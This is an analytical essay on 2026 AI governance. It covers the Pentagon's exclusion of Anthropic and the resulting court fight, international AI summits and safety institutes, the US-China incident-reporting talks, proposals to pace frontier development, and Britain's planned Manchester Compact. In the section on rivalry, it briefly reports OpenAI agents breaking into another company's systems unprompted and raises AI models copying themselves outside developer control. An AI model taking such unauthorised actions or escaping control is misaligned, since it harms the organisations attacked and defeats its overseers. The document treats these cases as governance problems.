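The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the judges gave less weight to a limited financial loss for one company than to keeping courts from managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during the war with Iran. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

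This is close to what scholars mean by securitisation. Officials presented a contract dispute as a threat to national security and took an exceptional measure under a power that Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes as rarely used. Among the audiences for this claim, the appeals court accepted it but the California court did not. Unlike most speeches about AI, the case involves a specific measure that at least one court would not have allowed without a convincing security reason.

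The dispute is weaker evidence about the effects of rivalry with China. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions China or an AI race. Both posts are about who commands the armed forces, and a government with no foreign competitor in AI could have had the same dispute with a supplier.

### Who should decide?

In a post after the April ruling, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". If every supplier added its own conditions, soldiers would have to know which company's rules applied to each tool. Getting an exception in an emergency would also be a problem. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call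 the company in real time to ask for one.

The two limits may also have been unnecessary. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Its own policy also requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But if the Pentagon does not plan to do these things, the limits should barely constrain it. Officials can also change a policy without asking Congress, but they need the supplier's consent to change a contract.

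Anthropic could refuse without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge will not bear a tank can decline to certify it without claiming to command the tank. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Democratic control requires that the government be able to get what the law allows from some supplier, but it does not require every company to provide it. If a model were irreplaceable, officials could try to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, and a court could examine the need.

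The argument from democratic control therefore justifies the Pentagon in ending the contract. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of contractors' work on military systems, since a limit there could affect an operation too. It does not justify telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or forbidding an aircraft maker to use it for payroll. The combined practical effect of the two rulings is fairly close to this position, although the judges disagreed about whether Anthropic posed a security risk.

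### What competitors agreed to

On 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei called its protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI stated similar principles but differed in who decides what those principles mean. Under Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract should allow any lawful use. A promise to follow surveillance law adds little if the concern is gaps in that law. OpenAI could still protect its principles through training and technical safeguards. These may restrain a user more than Anthropic's contract terms, which Anthropic had no way to enforce. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

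Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without AI, just as Google's refusal did not end Maven. A company acting alone can decide what it takes part in, but it has little control over what the state does while other companies are willing to sell. It can still force a public argument. Without Anthropic's refusal, few people outside the Pentagon would have heard of the "any lawful use" clause.

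A single dispute can show how a government uses its buying power against a company's public-interest limits, but not how often this happens. Companies that quietly accept a clause leave no court record, so the known cases overrepresent companies that resisted. If the Pentagon published the usage terms in all its AI contracts, researchers could get a better idea by comparing the terms from before and after January 2026. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, which suggests that the dispute had some effect on other companies, though those members had an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors.

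### The position in December 2026

The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

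After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might therefore choose to stop, even though Hegseth had no power to order it.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials and Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos, and news reports cited in the California case said that the NSA, part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy it. Anthropic also consulted officials before announcing its cryptographic findings in December.

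## The record of international cooperation

The US government could put pressure on Anthropic through contracts and American law, but it has no such power over DeepSeek, and Beijing has none over OpenAI. Limiting every leading developer therefore requires agreement between states. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and each ended with a published text, so we can compare who signed and what they promised.

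### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Main promises | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study the risks of frontier AI together and base policy on them | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Cooperate on safety research and on compatible rules | One of three priorities, with innovation and inclusion |
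| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Widen access to AI, prevent market concentration and limit environmental damage | Part of one of six priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Share AI resources and skills while respecting national sovereignty | One of seven themes |

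None of these texts is legally binding. A separate treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it. The treaty also lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, and these include much of what worries people about an AI race.

Safety took up a smaller part of each successive summit declaration. Counting priorities is a crude measure, because the host sets the agenda and chooses how many headings to divide it into. It is also easier to get 90 signatures on a text about sharing benefits than on one about restrictions. Still, the subject changed greatly between Bletchley, where governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and New Delhi, where they mostly discussed growth, skills and access.

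Access to AI is also a public-good goal. India and many poorer countries have more reason to fear being left without AI than being second to build superintelligence. In Paris, governments, companies and foundations launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million. In the texts, governments moved from preventing disasters to spreading benefits, mostly without saying who would pay. That shift doesn't show that they gave up public-good goals for commercial ones.

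The early summits had more practical results. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. China was not in that group, so although the summit is best known for including China, the closest cooperation was among American allies. In Seoul, China's government did not sign the leaders' text, but the Chinese company Zhipu joined the safety commitments. The signatory companies have kept those commitments unevenly.

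### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Vance was framing AI as a race and defending American companies against European rules.

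A British government spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on cybersecurity and sustainability. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Both explanations could be true, since the text was vague and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with a new American president.

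A government may decline to sign a text because it wants weaker rules or because it wants stronger ones, and a signature can be just as hard to interpret. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the summit's text because it did not require any such governance.

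### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test frontier models and study their risks. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse.

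The institute continued to support research on whether people can control AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that two of the institute's directors sent the prime minister on 29 November 2026. They wrote that no known method can ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will keep more capable systems safe.

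The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that this would end. The centre still makes voluntary testing agreements with companies and studies cyber and biological risks, but it must also assess foreign adversaries' AI and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That September it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

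Those new duties are among the clearest effects of rivalry on a public body. A centre that has to promote American technology as well as test it has a reason to be harder on foreign models, although its evaluation of a model such as DeepSeek can still be accurate and useful to the public. The centre could address suspicion of bias by publishing equally detailed results for American models.

Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China did not belong to it. The members ran joint tests to see whether they would get the same results from the same model, including in languages other than English. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They may have dropped the word "safety"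 to keep the United States in the network. That seems a reasonable concession if the tests continue, since governments can't agree on what level of ability is dangerous until they can measure it the same way.

### The United Nations and a body in Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's members serve as individuals, no more than two may share a nationality, and they may not cover military uses. The panel's design resembles that of the UN's climate panel, whose reports have given governments a common set of facts without prescribing policy.

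In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority, although it can't regulate anyone. The vote shows that the United States is isolated on this question, but it doesn't give the panel access to frontier models, most of which belong to American companies.

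In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China presents the organization as a way to share technology with developing countries. It would also give China influence over technical standards. Under its own plan, the United States aims to gain similar influence by exporting American chips and models. An African country could benefit from both offers, so rivalry may widen access to AI even as it makes common rules harder to agree on.

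Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun stressed the UN's central role but also said that China was ready to keep talking directly to the United States. China gives up little by supporting the UN, where many governments are friendly to it and the panel has no power to inspect Chinese companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

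The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks in September 2026, during a round in the United States.

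Days later Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match closely. Both describe a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. However, the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next meeting "by" November, while the Chinese government calls it AI and promises the meeting "in" November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

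玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics for the November meeting in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Officials would need to agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a side fails to do so. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

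Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, hoped for more. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that would go well beyond the nuclear one of 2024, but he gives two versions of it. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second, narrower version would permit the autonomous weapons that Anthropic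 refused to support, because a drone that picks a single target is not a major operation.

The Chinese accounts are vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The two governments have not published matching accounts, so the military agreement is known only from one participant's description of the conversation.

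It is also unclear how far the dialogue has progressed. In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the article still described the November dialogue as planned. By the end of that month, the two countries had publicly agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to any limits.

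### Does rivalry prevent cooperation?

Transformer argues that talk of an AI race is undermining international cooperation. Its examples include the criticism Senator Bernie Sanders received for discussing AI rules on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Bessent wrote at the time that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. A few months later he was negotiating with China about testing and incidents. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have thought that US leadership in AI ruled out negotiating with China.

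The Cold War offers some support for the second possibility. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. They were still rivals, and they cooperated partly for that reason, since friendly countries have little need of a hotline to explain an accidental missile launch.

AI creates a similar need. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone ordering the attack. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the NSA. A quick warning could prevent retaliation without reducing America's technical lead. This may be why the two governments agreed on an incident channel before anything else. They acted partly out of fear of accidents, which their distrust of each other made more dangerous.

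Agreements that would require a country to give up its lead are much harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the controls as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview said American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

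The Cold War rivals agreed their first limits on missile numbers in 1972, nine years after setting up the hotline. They could check compliance by counting each other's missile silos from satellites. AI is harder to check, although large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could itself help to monitor agreements. That would work only if each side trusted the monitoring system, and alignment researchers have not yet worked out how to show that such a system can be trusted.

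An older agreement would be a better model for the incident channel because it specifies when officials must make contact. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version could require each country to warn the other whenever a model breaks into a system in the other country without authorisation, or copies itself outside its developer's control.

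Even a well-designed channel can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is also vulnerable to trade disputes because it grew out of trade talks, and in September the two sides extended their tariff truce by only two months. Moving the dialogue to a permanent office, with technical staff from both countries, would make it less likely to end with the next tariff dispute.

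Rivalry has given the two governments a reason to warn each other and a reason to avoid shared limits. The models of racing imply that limits would become possible if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing to each other. Their leaders don't yet rank the risks that way. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good" and that the United States would not let any "globalist regulation" stifle it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

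### The turn towards pacing

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The request is notable because many such employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

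Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make the leading American developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training.

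Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the investor who had warned Trump against the testing order in May, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer regulation to benefit themselves, often by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company that spends billions on training would hardly notice, but that could ruin a start-up with $50 million. The leading companies would also gain if customers and investors saw official approval as proof of quality.

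The charge is reasonable to raise, but it fits parts of Amodei's plan badly. A law that covers only frontier developers would leave most start-ups alone, and the wait of 60 to 90 days would most affect the leading developer. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open models were 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. If competitors abroad did not wait, 60 days would use up about 45 percent of that lead, and 90 days about two-thirds. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models.

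Anthropic's request that the government have the power to block training is even harder to explain as self-interest. A company hoping to control its regulator would normally choose a friendlier one, and this government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and was still excluding the company from Pentagon systems.

The proposals may still serve the companies' interests. Amodei rejects a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic the most, and Anthropic has volunteered only for a 14-day wait. Evaluators who work inside a company may come to depend on it. If the companies' own experts write the tests, they may choose dangers they already know how to handle. Sacks and other opponents have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor and could lose from strict rules. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has been trying to catch up, wrote in August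 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The calls for restraint probably serve both the public and the companies making them. Lawmakers can secure the public benefit without deciding how sincere Amodei is. They can base the law's threshold on what a model can do, exempt companies far below it, pay evaluators from public funds and let outsiders see the rules. If a leading company still supported the law after those changes, its support would be a better response to Sacks than an essay. But American law would slow only American companies, so the plan depends on whether other countries accept something similar.

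### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the agreement the Manchester Compact and set out its central principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

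The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the mid-December G20 leaders' summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet.

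The central principle will be the easiest part to agree on, because Xi and Bessent already use almost the same words for it. Incident reporting and independent checks would add more to what governments promised at Bletchley, because outsiders can tell whether a company filed a report or admitted an inspector. Trump is also more likely to call these measures globalist regulation than any other part. G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, but in November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg without the United States, which boycotted the meeting. A compact without the United States would leave out the government with legal power over most frontier developers, though those companies could still sign individually, as they did in Seoul.

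Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his announcement and planned to speak to Altman. He needs to know what their companies are seeing, but the compact would restrain these same people. Britain also has a commercial interest in being where AI companies go for testing. Publishing the standards for discussion before governments adopt them gives smaller developers and critics a chance to object.

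Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids binding British companies to rules that nobody else follows, but it also lets the least willing government decide when Britain acts. The institute's letter gives little reason to think Britain has time to wait. Ministers could require AI developers to report dangerous incidents within 24 hours, the deadline that Britain's cybersecurity bill sets for serious attacks, giving them a working rule to show other governments in Manchester.
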